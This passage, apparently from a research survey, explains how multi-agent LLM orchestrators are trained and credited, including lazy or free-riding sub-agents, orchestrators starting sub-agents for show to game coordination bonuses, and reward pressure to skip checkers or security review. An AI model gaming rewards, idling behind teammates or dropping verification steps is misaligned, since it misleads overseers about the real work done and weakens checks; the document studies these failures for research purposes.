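Orchestrator-8B repeatedly reasons about the current state, calls a tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a Python interpreter, and models ranging from small mathematics specialists to GPT-5. During training, Su and colleagues varied which tools were available and what they cost, so that the orchestrator had to use each tool's description instead of learning to always prefer the same tool.

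An attempt that fails to solve the task earns nothing. For a successful attempt, the training program rescales correctness, cost, time and the number of calls to each tool from 0 to 1 within the group of attempts, then adds them up, weighted by a user's preferences. Suppose the user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5, and everything else a weight of 0. Attempt A solves the task for 5 cents, attempt B solves it for 25 cents, and attempt C fails for 5 cents. A earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, B earns 1 + 0 = 1, and C earns 0, so the orchestrator gains nothing by failing cheaply. The tool-call terms are cruder, because they count calls to a favoured tool whether or not those calls were useful.

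Su and colleagues tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many disciplines), FRAMES (questions that require combining facts) and τ²-Bench (customer-service tasks that involve changing records). The systems in the first three rows used the same models and tools. GPT-5 in the last row had basic tools such as search and code, but could not call other models.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
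|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| GPT-5 as a prompted orchestrator | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |
| GPT-5 with basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |

The costs are averages over the first two benchmarks. The comparison with plain Qwen3-8B best shows what training added, which was six to eight points on every benchmark at a third of the cost. The lead over GPT-5 is less certain, because OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, and Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7.

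GPT-5 did much worse when it had other models to call, because it kept delegating to the smaller GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B instead relied heavily on GPT-5. A strong model isn't necessarily good at choosing which models to delegate to, and here a much smaller model learned to choose better.

### Learning when to stop

Zhang surveyed work up to 4 May 2026 and found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Most systems ended a run after a fixed number of steps or on an outside signal. Zhang suggested adding a stop action and training it with a reward that subtracts cost.

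Puppeteer, which is in the same pool, already comes very close to this. Its orchestrator can choose to end the run, extra steps reduce the reward, and Dang and colleagues credit part of the savings to the orchestrator learning to stop sooner. The gap therefore looks narrower than the survey suggests, although the reported accuracy gains could come from better stopping, a better choice of agents, or both.

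Two later systems also train stopping along with other decisions. In *Orchestra-o1* (2026), the main agent either delegates or gives its final answer at every step, and a judge model grades that decision. The orchestrator in *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) decides after each stage whether to continue. Its training directly targets the stages and plans, and it learns to stop only indirectly. Neither paper shows how well an orchestrator would do if researchers trained and tested its stopping separately.

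This decision matters for safety because it can determine whether the work is checked at all. If the web shop's checker rarely finds a fault, an orchestrator that loses reward for each step may learn to merge the changes without calling the checker.

### Comparing decisions from the same starting point

Liu and colleagues also worked on credit assignment. Their orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, sets an intermediate goal, plans how to reach it, and delegates the plan to frozen sub-agents, which carry out independent parts in parallel. It then sets the next goal.

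During training, the program returns to an earlier decision, keeps everything before it, has the orchestrator decide again, and reruns all the later work. In the web shop, it could return to the point after the planner located the fault and compare giving the repair to one coder with splitting it between two. Because the history is the same, differences in the results are more likely to come from that decision, though chance still affects them.

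To allow for luck, the performance reward depends on how many attempts were made with a decision. It is the estimated probability that the decision leads to success more often than a hypothetical decision that failed every time in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, and four in four earn 0.996. Two successes in four earn 0.92, more than one in one, because the reward measures how strong the evidence is that a decision can work rather than how often it works. Separate rewards favour plans that cost less than the alternatives and plans that are well formed and run without errors.

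Replacing these shared histories with independent attempts increased costs and lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points across mathematics, simulated physical and shopping tasks, and research questions. Removing the cost reward lowered scores by at most 1.7 points but made the sub-agents write 24% to 82% more text. The trained orchestrator also avoided the collapse that affects many routers. The cheaper sub-agent's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks.

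### Scoring a plan without carrying it out

All these methods can score a plan only after the sub-agents have carried it out, so training takes many model calls. The Conductor, a small model, was trained for 200 updates with 256 samples each, which means at least 51,000 plans. At about three calls per plan, the sub-agents answered roughly 150,000 requests.

Scoring the plan itself would avoid most of this cost. *OrchBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestration plans, does this by simulation. The model under test writes rules that assign subtasks to agents and determine which results they pass on. A program rejects the plan if it omits tasks or uses too many agents. Otherwise, it calculates the outcome from preset figures for each subtask, such as how much text it needs, how long it takes and how well its result survives being shortened. The same plan always gets the same score, and because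 no sub-agent runs, a sub-agent's chance mistake can't lower the score of a good plan.

*OrchBench* is a test, but a developer could use a similar score as a training reward. The orchestrator would then learn what works in the simulator, which may fail in real use. If the preset figures rate coder B the same on every pricing job, the orchestrator will not learn to avoid giving coder B the jobs it gets wrong.

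A learned reward model, which predicts a plan's score from its text, would be more flexible but could be exploited in other ways. Such a model might use criteria like those in *Orchestra-o1*, whose judge grades decisions on four points, including whether the choice of tools and the assignment of subtasks are reasonable. But a plan can look reasonable and still fail, and DeepSeek-AI found that large-scale training tends to exploit learned graders. Developers could limit the risk by running a random sample of the plans in full and checking whether the predictions still match the results, though this would take back some of the computation saved by scoring plans without running them.

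### Searching for a workflow instead of training a model

Developers can also improve orchestration without changing any weights, for example through workflow search. AFlow represents a workflow as code and improves it using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of options and focuses mostly on the promising ones.

In the web shop, a search of this kind might start with a program that sends every bug to one coder. A language model proposes a change, such as adding a checker. The search runs the new version on a validation set of, say, 50 old bugs and records how many it repairs. It then picks a version to change next, usually one with a high score but sometimes one it has hardly explored, so that it doesn't miss better ideas by focusing on an early high scorer. When the budget runs out, the company keeps the version that scored best.

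The result is a program that people can read, edit and store. It typically serves a whole class of tasks, whereas a trained orchestrator can write a new plan for every request but stores what it has learned in billions of numbers. Both methods favor whatever raises the score. If the score counts only repaired bugs, a search will keep a workflow that skips the security review when this repairs one more bug, and reinforcement learning would likewise reinforce a plan that skips it. With only 50 bugs to test on, the winning workflow may also have scored highest partly by luck.

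Trained orchestrators have mostly done better than AFlow, but not by much. In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave AFlow the same sub-agents as their trained system. The trained system scored 66.3% on AIME 2024 and 61.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 62.5% and 53.3% for AFlow, but AFlow was ahead by 0.2 points on GPQA. When Dang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the only model, their trained Puppeteer averaged 0.615 and AFlow averaged 0.536. Both comparisons come from researchers presenting their own trained systems.

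### When a learned team beats a single agent

Ke and colleagues investigated when using several agents is worthwhile. Their orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, writes the entire plan in one step and receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In pilot experiments, coordinating several agents often helped little, even on hard math problems such as those from the AIME.

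To find out why, the researchers generated problems whose structure they could control. With a weak model as the sub-agent, the trained team beat a single agent on most kinds of problem, except long chains in which each step depends on the last, which leave little work to divide. With a stronger sub-agent, GPT-OSS-120B, the team's advantage largely disappeared. They concluded that teams help most when the sub-agent can nearly do the task on its own but isn't yet reliable.

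With the stronger sub-agent, the team still had one advantage. When the researchers planted false notes in the problems, the single agent's accuracy fell almost to zero, while the team did far better. In one example, the orchestrator gave conflicting parts of the problem to different agents and added a final agent to weigh their answers. However, the orchestrator had trained on problems with false notes, while the single agent had no extra training, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of using a team from the benefit of that training.

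On the public benchmarks AIME and GPQA, Ke and colleagues allowed the orchestrator at most one sub-agent. It could choose one that reasons step by step, votes among several answers, stages a debate or revises its own work. After 20 training steps, it delegated every problem whole, mostly to the debating or self-revising agent. It had in effect become a router, and it beat the best of these agents by about four points on each AIME set and one point on GPQA. For questions that required searching many documents, they removed the limit. The orchestrator learned to run three or four searches in parallel and answered 11.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.6% for a single research agent.

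The finding about mathematics does not always hold. With GPT-5-mini as the sub-agent, Liu and colleagues' orchestrator solved 73.2% of the AIME 2024 problems, while a single agent that reflected on its mistakes and tried again solved 60.7%. Ke and colleagues' explanation fits better with the Conductor's smaller gain on AIME 2025, where its best worker already solved about 90% of the problems alone. How much a team helps seems to depend on the subject, the sub-agents, how much they can reason, and what the single agent may do with the same budget.

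Training the orchestrator also seems to matter more than its general ability. In Ke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 prompted to act as the orchestrator scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, 11 points below their trained model. GPT-5 also did poorly in Su and colleagues' experiment. Together, these results are good evidence that models of that generation didn't orchestrate well without training. Newer models may do better, especially if their developers have trained them to delegate.

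What an orchestrator learns with one set of sub-agents may not carry over to another. When Ke and colleagues ran the published Orchestrator-8B with their own sub-agents, it solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while one of those sub-agents, working alone and reasoning step by step, solved 50.0%. They caution that their setup may differ from the one it was trained in. When Su and colleagues replaced the models Orchestrator-8B could call with unfamiliar ones, it still beat every prompted orchestrator they tried, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1 to 22.0 and its cost almost quadrupled. Some of that drop must come from the new models themselves, since they did not include GPT-5. Liu and colleagues' orchestrator, by contrast, improved when they added a third sub-agent. A company that replaces its coding models every few months would still need to retest its orchestrator each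 time, because habits that helped with the old model may hurt results with the new one.

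## Training all the agents together

Frozen sub-agents keep the same weaknesses throughout training, so an orchestrator can safely learn to work around them. Joint training updates the sub-agents' weights too. If the orchestrator has learned to send web pages to coder A, and coder B then becomes better at them than A, the orchestrator is now choosing the wrong coder. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it keeps changing during training.

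Joint training also makes credit assignment harder. The system still gets one score per attempt, but training now uses it to update several agents that may have contributed very differently.

### The idle coder's reward

Suppose the web-shop system tries the repair four times and the company trains both coders with basic GRPO. As in the earlier example, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

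| Attempt | Coder A | Coder B | Hidden tests | Advantage for both coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrects both faults | Replies that no change is needed | Pass | +1 |
| 2 | Corrects the price function | Corrects the page | Pass | +1 |
| 3 | Breaks the rounding | Corrects the page | Fail | −1 |
| 4 | Breaks the rounding | Replies that no change is needed | Fail | −1 |

In the first attempt, coder B did nothing and got the same +1 as coder A, which solved the whole task. In the third attempt, coder B did its job properly but got −1.

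Errors like these partly cancel out over many attempts. In this group, coder B earned +1 once and −1 once for idling, and the same for working, so the group doesn't push it either way. With nothing to discourage idling, even slight pressure towards shorter or cheaper work could make coder B idle, as long as coder A can cover for it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that shared final rewards can encourage such free-riding.

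### A trained team with a lazy agent

Free-riding has occurred in a team trained with ReMA, a 2025 method in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. A meta-thinking agent breaks the problem down and sets the next goal, and a reasoning agent does the calculations and proofs. Both agents are the same model with different prompts. Only the final answer earns a reward, and every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage.

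Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that after this training the reasoning agent often left its replies blank, or merely summarised or copied what the meta-thinking agent had written. To measure each agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less than the meta-thinking agent, which was solving the tasks almost alone.

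Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training. This is a difference of three problems and could easily be chance. The blank replies and the loss of influence are better evidence that something went wrong. A prompt telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

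The researchers blame ReMA's training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns to stop attempts with many turns from dominating. Suppose two attempts succeed with an advantage of +1, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn counts for 0.5 in the short attempt and 0.25 in the long one, so training more strongly reinforces the choices that led to the short attempt. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent did have fewer turns.

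This explanation is only partly convincing. Zhang and colleagues write that the formula also penalises short failures less than long ones, but by the same arithmetic, each turn of the short failure gets −0.5 and each turn of the long one gets −0.25. The formula favours short attempts when they succeed and long ones when they fail, so the overall effect depends on how often each happens.

The researchers made three changes to reduce laziness. They stopped dividing by the number of turns, which helped but didn't eliminate the problem. They also gave credit to messages that influenced the next one, averaging over similar messages in different attempts because a single attempt gives a noisy estimate. Finally, since a more active reasoning agent can be misled by its own earlier mistakes, they trained it to discard its previous work and start again when that helps. They report that the full method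 reduces laziness. In their MATH500 comparison, a fourth configuration, apparently this method, scored 78.4%.

Influence is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a confident mistake can strongly influence the next message. The method still depends on the final score to distinguish good influence from bad.

### Longer attempts and missing comparisons

Zhang's survey makes two general, informal observations about why credit is hard to assign in agent teams, and supports them with arguments rather than proofs.

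Shared credit becomes less informative about each decision as attempts get longer. If a score were the sum of n independent and equally important decisions, each would account for 1/n of the variation in the score, which is half for two decisions and 1% for a hundred. Training then needs many more attempts to distinguish a useful decision from a lucky one. Real decisions are neither independent nor equally important, so the exact rate will differ from 1/n, and the survey doesn't specify it.

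The other problem, already mentioned, is that a run with a sub-agent doesn't show whether the sub-agent helped. Comparing different attempts can be misleading. Suppose coder A alone fixes 90% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones, and adding coder B raises the success rate on hard bugs to 50%. If the orchestrator calls coder B for every hard bug and no easy ones, its runs will succeed 50% of the time with coder B and 90% of the time without. Coder B will look harmful even though it raises the success rate on hard bugs. To measure coder B's effect, the training program has to try both calling it and not calling it from the same point in a run, or else make strong assumptions about the choice it didn't try.

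### Separate averages for each agent

Another problem, which a simple change to GRPO addresses, is that agents often take part in different attempts. Suppose the planner takes part only in attempts 1, 3 and 4, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Ordinary GRPO gives its text +1, −1 and −1, which is negative on balance. The planner may have done nothing wrong, since the orchestrator may call it mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

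Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, compare each agent only with its own record:

A_i,k = (r_i − mean_k) / standard deviation_k

Here k is the agent, and the mean and standard deviation are computed only from the steps in which that agent acted. The planner's mean is 0.33 and its standard deviation is 0.47, so its advantages become about +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, which add to zero. The researchers show mathematically that a large mismatch between an agent's rewards and the team average can cause sudden, very large updates to that agent's weights.

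The Dr. MAS paper tested its method on a team of three agents that answer questions by searching. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent finds it, and an answer agent writes the reply. The average score over four setups rose from about 34.7 with ordinary GRPO to 40.0 with Dr. MAS, a gain of 5.3 points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 15.2%. Most of the gain came from one setup, in which each agent had its own seven-billion-parameter model. Dr. MAS scored 43.8 there, while ordinary GRPO scored 28.0 because the team learned to stop calling the search agent. The other three setups gained between about 1 and 2.4 points.

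A single agent trained with GRPO, using a model of the same size, scored 42.1. The team scored 14 points lower than this with uncorrected joint training and only 1.7 points higher with the corrected version.

Dr. MAS makes training more stable, but it doesn't solve free-riding. If both coders act once in every attempt, each coder's average is the same as the team's, so the idle coder still gets +1.

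### Rerunning an attempt with one change

The training program can measure an agent's contribution by running the task again without that agent and comparing the results. In the web shop's first attempt, the repair would still pass without coder B, so coder B would get 1 − 1 = 0 credit. Li and colleagues use this comparison in a method called CCPO. It often improved a two-agent team's performance in mathematics, although the gains varied across models and datasets.

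If the planner is removed, the coders receive an empty plan, which they would rarely or never see in normal use, and they may fail for that reason alone. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing an agent's message instead of removing the agent. Its method, C3, uses the same kind of rerun as Liu and colleagues' training method, but for any agent's message. The agent writes alternative messages, and the program runs the rest of the task several times with each one.

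For example, suppose the planner writes two plans for the same bug, and the coders and checker carry out each plan four times. Plan 1 passes the tests in three of its four runs and plan 2 in one, so their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. C3 compares each plan's average reward with the average of the alternatives, so plan 1 gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and plan 2 gets −0.5. Random variation in the coders' work still affects these scores, but it averages out with more reruns.

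Chen and colleagues trained a team of two four-billion-parameter agents, one that plans a solution and one that writes it out. With answers limited to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), the team averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five training runs with C3, and 74.5% with MAGRPO, which gives every message in an attempt the same credit. On GSM8K, an easier set, the team scored 93.4% with either method. When the researchers raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and trained one model per method, C3 raised the untrained team's average score on four benchmarks by 2.26 points. MAPPO, which trains an extra network to predict how well each decision will turn out, raised it by 1.17 points.

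Reruns require fewer new messages than starting over because the program reuses everything before the changed message. For example, two plans with four continuations each require 10 messages, while eight separate attempts require 16. But the method only works if the program can restore everything that affects the later steps. If coder A's first attempt changed the web shop's test database and nobody reset it, the comparison would be invalid.

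C3 also reports measurements relevant to the survey's observation about long attempts. The researchers split the reruns in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's alternative messages in the same order. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, agreement was 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.15 with five agents and 0.01 with ten, even though every chain had the same number of reruns per message. Most of the drop came from smaller real differences between the messages rather than from extra noise, so what the first agent wrote barely mattered in the ten-agent chain.

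What an agent does can matter more than how many agents follow it, though. A workflow with four turns reached 0.46, while a chain of three agents reached only 0.16.

### Shapley shares

Removal also assigns credit oddly when two agents can replace each other. If either coder could always make the repair alone, removing one would never change the result, so both would get zero credit for a successful repair. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoids this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced SHARP, which applies the Shapley value to teams of language models.

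For two coders, where v is the success rate of a given team, coder A's share is

½ [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Suppose the repair succeeds 60% of the time with coder A alone, 20% with coder B alone, 90% with both, and 0% with neither. Coder A adds 60 points if it joins first and 70 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 65 points. Coder B adds 20 if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so its share is 25. The shares add up to 90, the success rate of the full team. If each coder always succeeds alone, each gets half the credit. If coder A always succeeds alone and coder B never adds anything, coder B gets zero.

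The number of runs needed to calculate exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents can form 32 teams, counting the empty one, and each team would need several attempts to estimate its success rate. Many of those teams would also lack an agent that the others depend on, the same problem as with removal. Zhang adds that it is an open question how to apply Shapley values when the orchestrator can change the number of agents during a task.

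### When shared credit works

Some teams learn well without any of these corrections. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained groups of four identical agents with no orchestrator and no assigned roles. The agents work at the same time and decide for themselves when to send messages and when to read them. Eight separate teams try each problem, and every piece of text that a team's members write gets that team's advantage. The reward is

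success × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

A team that succeeds using half its allowance gets 0.875, and a team that fails gets 0 however little it used.

In one task, each of four agents knows a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in order. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, and most learned to have each agent send its number to everyone once. When each agent was instead rewarded only for its own answer, success fell to 13%. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so the agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers, and many stopped sending their own.

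This result probably differs from those on lazy agents because no agent in this task can cover for an idle one. If an agent neither shares its own number nor collects the others', the whole team fails, so the shared reward discourages idling. In the web shop, coder A can make coder B's repair, so the shared reward does not discourage B from idling.

The second task was to find the exit from a branching set of rooms. Agents that could send messages divided up the search, and removing messages lowered success by 19 percentage points. Rewarding agents individually worked about as well as the shared reward, because any agent could reach the exit alone and its teammates' reports helped it get there. Six communicating agents beat six agents trained to work alone by about seven points. With four agents, the advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

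Jha and colleagues also report several failures. Teams of sixteen struggled to collect everyone's numbers. Four communicating agents were no better than four independent ones at finding the exit when they had no example searches to learn from first. Some agents submitted wrong answers despite having all the information, repeated a teammate's search or trusted an unchecked report. The experiments used small models and one training run per condition. They also had no orchestrator, so they can't show whether training the sub-agents is better than training an orchestrator alone.

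### Crediting sub-agents for their reports

Hierarchical training assigns credit separately to the main agent and its sub-agents. The survey lists M-GRPO, a hierarchical version of GRPO, as an example of credit assigned by role. LEAD-RL also separates the two levels, and *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares it directly with training the main agent alone.

Their system answers questions by searching the web. The main agent can start up to 16 sub-agents, and each investigates one question and writes a report. All of them use the same model. The main agent gets the ordinary team advantage, based only on whether the final answer is correct. For the sub-agents, a separate judge model reads each report, the evidence behind it and the correct answer, then labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. The label determines how much of the team's advantage the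 sub-agent receives:

| Label | Team advantage +1 | Team advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The program then reduces these values so that the sub-agents don't outweigh the main agent, however many there are. If the judge isn't confident, it treats the report as neutral.

This prevents training from penalizing good research because the team failed, or reinforcing a misleading report because the team succeeded anyway. It doesn't fully solve free-riding, since a sub-agent that returns a vague, inconclusive report would usually count as neutral and still share in the team's success.

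The researchers started from a model that had already learned from examples of delegation, and compared three ways of continuing with reinforcement learning. These are the results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard factual questions that need extensive searching:

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% |
| Main agent only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% |
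| All agents, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% |

LEAD-RL beat training the main agent alone by 3.1 points, and its longest chain of dependent steps was shorter. Joint training with shared credit made the sub-agents' reports worse than before training, as one would expect if it often rewarded the wrong reports. However, the judge's labels are weaker evidence than the final answers, because LEAD-RL trained on labels of the same kind.

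There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. First, the LEAD-RL run lasted 60 updates, while the other two lasted 34 and 35, although the researchers used the same validation questions to choose which version from each run to test. Second, the gain over the starting model was only one point. The underlying model scored 58.0% with the same team structure before it learned from examples, so learning from examples produced most of the improvement. Wu and colleagues also found that after about 50 updates, the agents began to search more without answering more questions correctly.

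### Is joint training worth it?

The BrowseComp experiment is the most direct evidence here that training sub-agents can beat leaving them fixed. It also suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the rule for assigning credit. With shared credit, training all the agents beat training only the main agent by just 0.6 points, and both trained systems did worse than the starting model.

Training with fixed sub-agents can also create a mismatch when one model plays every role. If the company trains that model as an orchestrator and then uses the new version for the sub-agents too, the orchestrator works with sub-agents it never trained with. Joint training avoids this.

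But joint training can fail in more ways. Besides the team that stopped searching, Chen and colleagues saw MAGRPO break down late in a run with the longer token limit, as the model drifted far from where it started and its answers grew until they hit the limit. Agents that learn together may also settle on wording that only they can interpret. Joint training also requires models whose weights the developer can update, which usually means open models. An orchestrator with frozen sub-agents can call the strongest commercial models, as the Conductor did.

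Sub-agents have to run during training even when they are frozen, so joint training mainly adds the computation needed to update them. This addition is moderate if all the agents share one set of weights, but separate models each need their own updates and memory. Feng and colleagues save memory by unloading inactive models. Assigning credit more finely adds further work, such as rerunning parts of the task or judging reports. Each LEAD-RL update used 128 complete attempts with up to 16 sub-agents in each, so the judge could have up to 2,048 reports to read per update.

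## How rewards for good coordination are gamed

An orchestrator can learn about delegation only from attempts in which it delegates. Suppose the web shop's orchestrator can also write code, and its own repairs pass the hidden tests 60% of the time. When it delegates, its job descriptions are vague at first, and only 50% of the repairs pass. If the test result is the only reward, training makes working alone more likely. Soon the orchestrator hardly delegates, so it gets little practice at writing the clearer job descriptions that would have raised the pass rate to 80%.

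Developers add orchestration rewards to get training past this point. A bonus of 0.2 for starting sub-agents would raise the average reward for delegating from 0.5 to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone, so the orchestrator would keep practising delegation. Other orchestration rewards depend on speed-up or on how well the orchestrator split the task or combined the results. Such rewards are still uncommon. Zhang assigned seven of the 84 works and systems in the survey's wider pool to this family.

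But a bonus for coordination is itself a proxy, and there may be easier ways to earn it than coordinating well.

### How Moonshot trained its Agent Swarm

Moonshot's Agent Swarm, Zhang's clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, used two such bonuses. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report for an open model with about a trillion parameters, describes the training. The model acts as the orchestrator and has two special tools. One creates a sub-agent with a name and standing instructions, and the other gives that sub-agent a task. Many sub-agents can work at the same time, and each returns a single message when it finishes.

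Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed to avoid dividing credit among the agents and to keep training stable. For efficiency, it began with small sub-agents and later moved to larger ones.

A common failure in this kind of training is that the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. To prevent it, the company used this reward:

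r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

Here r_perf is the task reward, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses.

The second bonus is meant to correct a flaw in the first. An orchestrator that earns a reward for starting sub-agents can start dozens of them without usefully dividing the task. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and classifies it as reward hacking, but does not report how often it happened.

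The table below uses the web shop to show how the bonuses interact. The numbers are invented, and each bonus is worth at most 0.2. In the last two rows, the orchestrator repairs the bug itself and starts sub-agents only to appear to delegate.

| What the orchestrator does | Task reward only | With the bonus for starting sub-agents | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
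| Delegates the repair, and 90% of subtasks finish | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Starts sub-agents for show, and none finish | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Starts sub-agents for show, with trivial jobs that all finish | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With only the first bonus, the orchestrator earns more reward by starting sub-agents that do no useful work than by delegating the repair. With the second bonus added, real delegation earns more again, but only until the orchestrator starts assigning trivial jobs, such as listing the files in a folder.

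Moonshot gradually reduced the weights on both bonuses to zero during training, which removes the reason to cheat. In the example, both kinds of show then earn 0.60 again, while an orchestrator that has practised real delegation earns 0.80. But an orchestrator that spent the bonus period starting sub-agents for show hasn't had that practice, and will probably go back to working alone.

How well fading works also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, so even a tiny bonus can have a large effect. Suppose four attempts all pass the tests and two of them also earn a bonus of 0.01 for starting sub-agents. The rewards are 1.01, 1.01, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then reinforces starting sub-agents as strongly as it would normally reinforce passing the tests, and this continues until the bonus's weight is practically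 zero. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the spread. The same four attempts get advantages of +0.005 and −0.005, so the effect of the bonus shrinks along with its weight.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also encouraged delegation by writing training tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel.

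The limit counted critical steps, which are the steps on the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. At each stage of a run, the count adds the main agent's steps to those of the longest sub-agent branch that it starts at that stage:

critical steps = sum over stages of (main agent's steps + longest branch's steps)

If the main agent takes 4 steps and runs three sub-agents in parallel for 10 steps each, the run has 4 + 10 = 14 critical steps, although the agents took 34 steps in all. Under a limit of 20 critical steps, a single agent would run out before finishing the same 30 steps of searching and would miss the task reward. The limit therefore favours delegation even without a bonus for it.

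Starting another sub-agent reduces the number of critical steps only if it shortens the longest branch. This removes one motive for starting sub-agents for show, but it doesn't discourage redundant work. Three more sub-agents that repeat the searches of the first three would leave the number of critical steps at 14 while nearly doubling the total work.

Counting critical steps also discourages checking. A checker has to wait for the coders, so its steps always lie on the longest chain. Leaving out a checker that takes 6 steps saves at least 6 critical steps, while leaving out one of two coders that work in parallel and take equally long saves none. An orchestrator under a tight limit may therefore learn to drop the check first, unless dropping it lowers the task reward.

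### What Moonshot reports

According to Kimi's launch post, a K2.5 swarm can have up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls. In Moonshot's own tests, the swarm answered 78.4% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. The swarm also scored higher on WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts from the web (79.0% compared with 72.7%), and on a benchmark that Moonshot designed to favour dividing the work (58.3% compared with 41.6%).

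The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp overstates the benefit of coordination. A single agent scored 74.9% when it could discard its history each time its context filled up, which leaves the swarm ahead by only 3.5 points. Much of the swarm's advantage probably also comes from keeping contexts short, because each sub-agent starts with an empty context and returns only its conclusions. The swarm could also do far more work than its short critical path suggests, because its main agent had at most 15 steps on BrowseComp but each sub-agent could take up to 100.

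Moonshot reports that the swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach a given score on WideSearch, with a larger reduction at higher scores. It presents this as cutting running time by up to 4.5 times, which would follow if steps took about equally long. It also reports an 80% reduction in running time in internal tests.

Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, but the step limit and the choice of tasks also favored these increases, so we can't tell how much the bonuses contributed. A sample run in the report is similarly weak evidence that the model had learned when to delegate. A user gave the model 24 hours of video-game footage in 32 files and asked for a web page about it. The model started 32 sub-agents, one for each file, and later nine more to cut clips. But its reasoning refers to a file containing an instruction to use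 parallel sub-agents for large videos.

Kimi's page for K2.6 gives higher limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, but Moonshot has not disclosed how the model's training data and methods differ from K2.5's. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, a context window of a million tokens and further reinforcement learning. It is unclear from these details whether Moonshot kept, changed or dropped the two bonuses.

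### Why speed-up can mislead

Critical steps depend on how large a task is, so researchers often report a ratio instead. Wu and colleagues define speed-up as

speed-up = total steps / critical steps

In the example with three sub-agents, the speed-up is 34/14, or about 2.4. If the main agent also sends out three redundant copies, the total rises to 64 and the speed-up to 64/14, or about 4.6, but the answer is no better and arrives no sooner. This assumes the extra copies add no steps for the main agent, which is realistic here because Wu and colleagues count a call that starts several sub-agents as one step.

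A system can also raise the ratio without using copies. Suppose one sub-agent needs 10 steps and the other two need only 4 each. The speed-up is 22/14, or about 1.6. If the two quick sub-agents keep searching until the slow one finishes, the speed-up rises to 2.4. A reward for speed-up would therefore encourage unnecessary searching.

Wu and colleagues warn that redundant sub-agents can inflate speed-up, and they left it out of the reward. Their BrowseComp results show how it behaves when nobody is optimising it:

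| Training | Correct answers | Critical steps per question | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Main agent only | 70.39% | 422 | 1.42 |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.00% | 323 | 1.39 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 244 | 1.71 |

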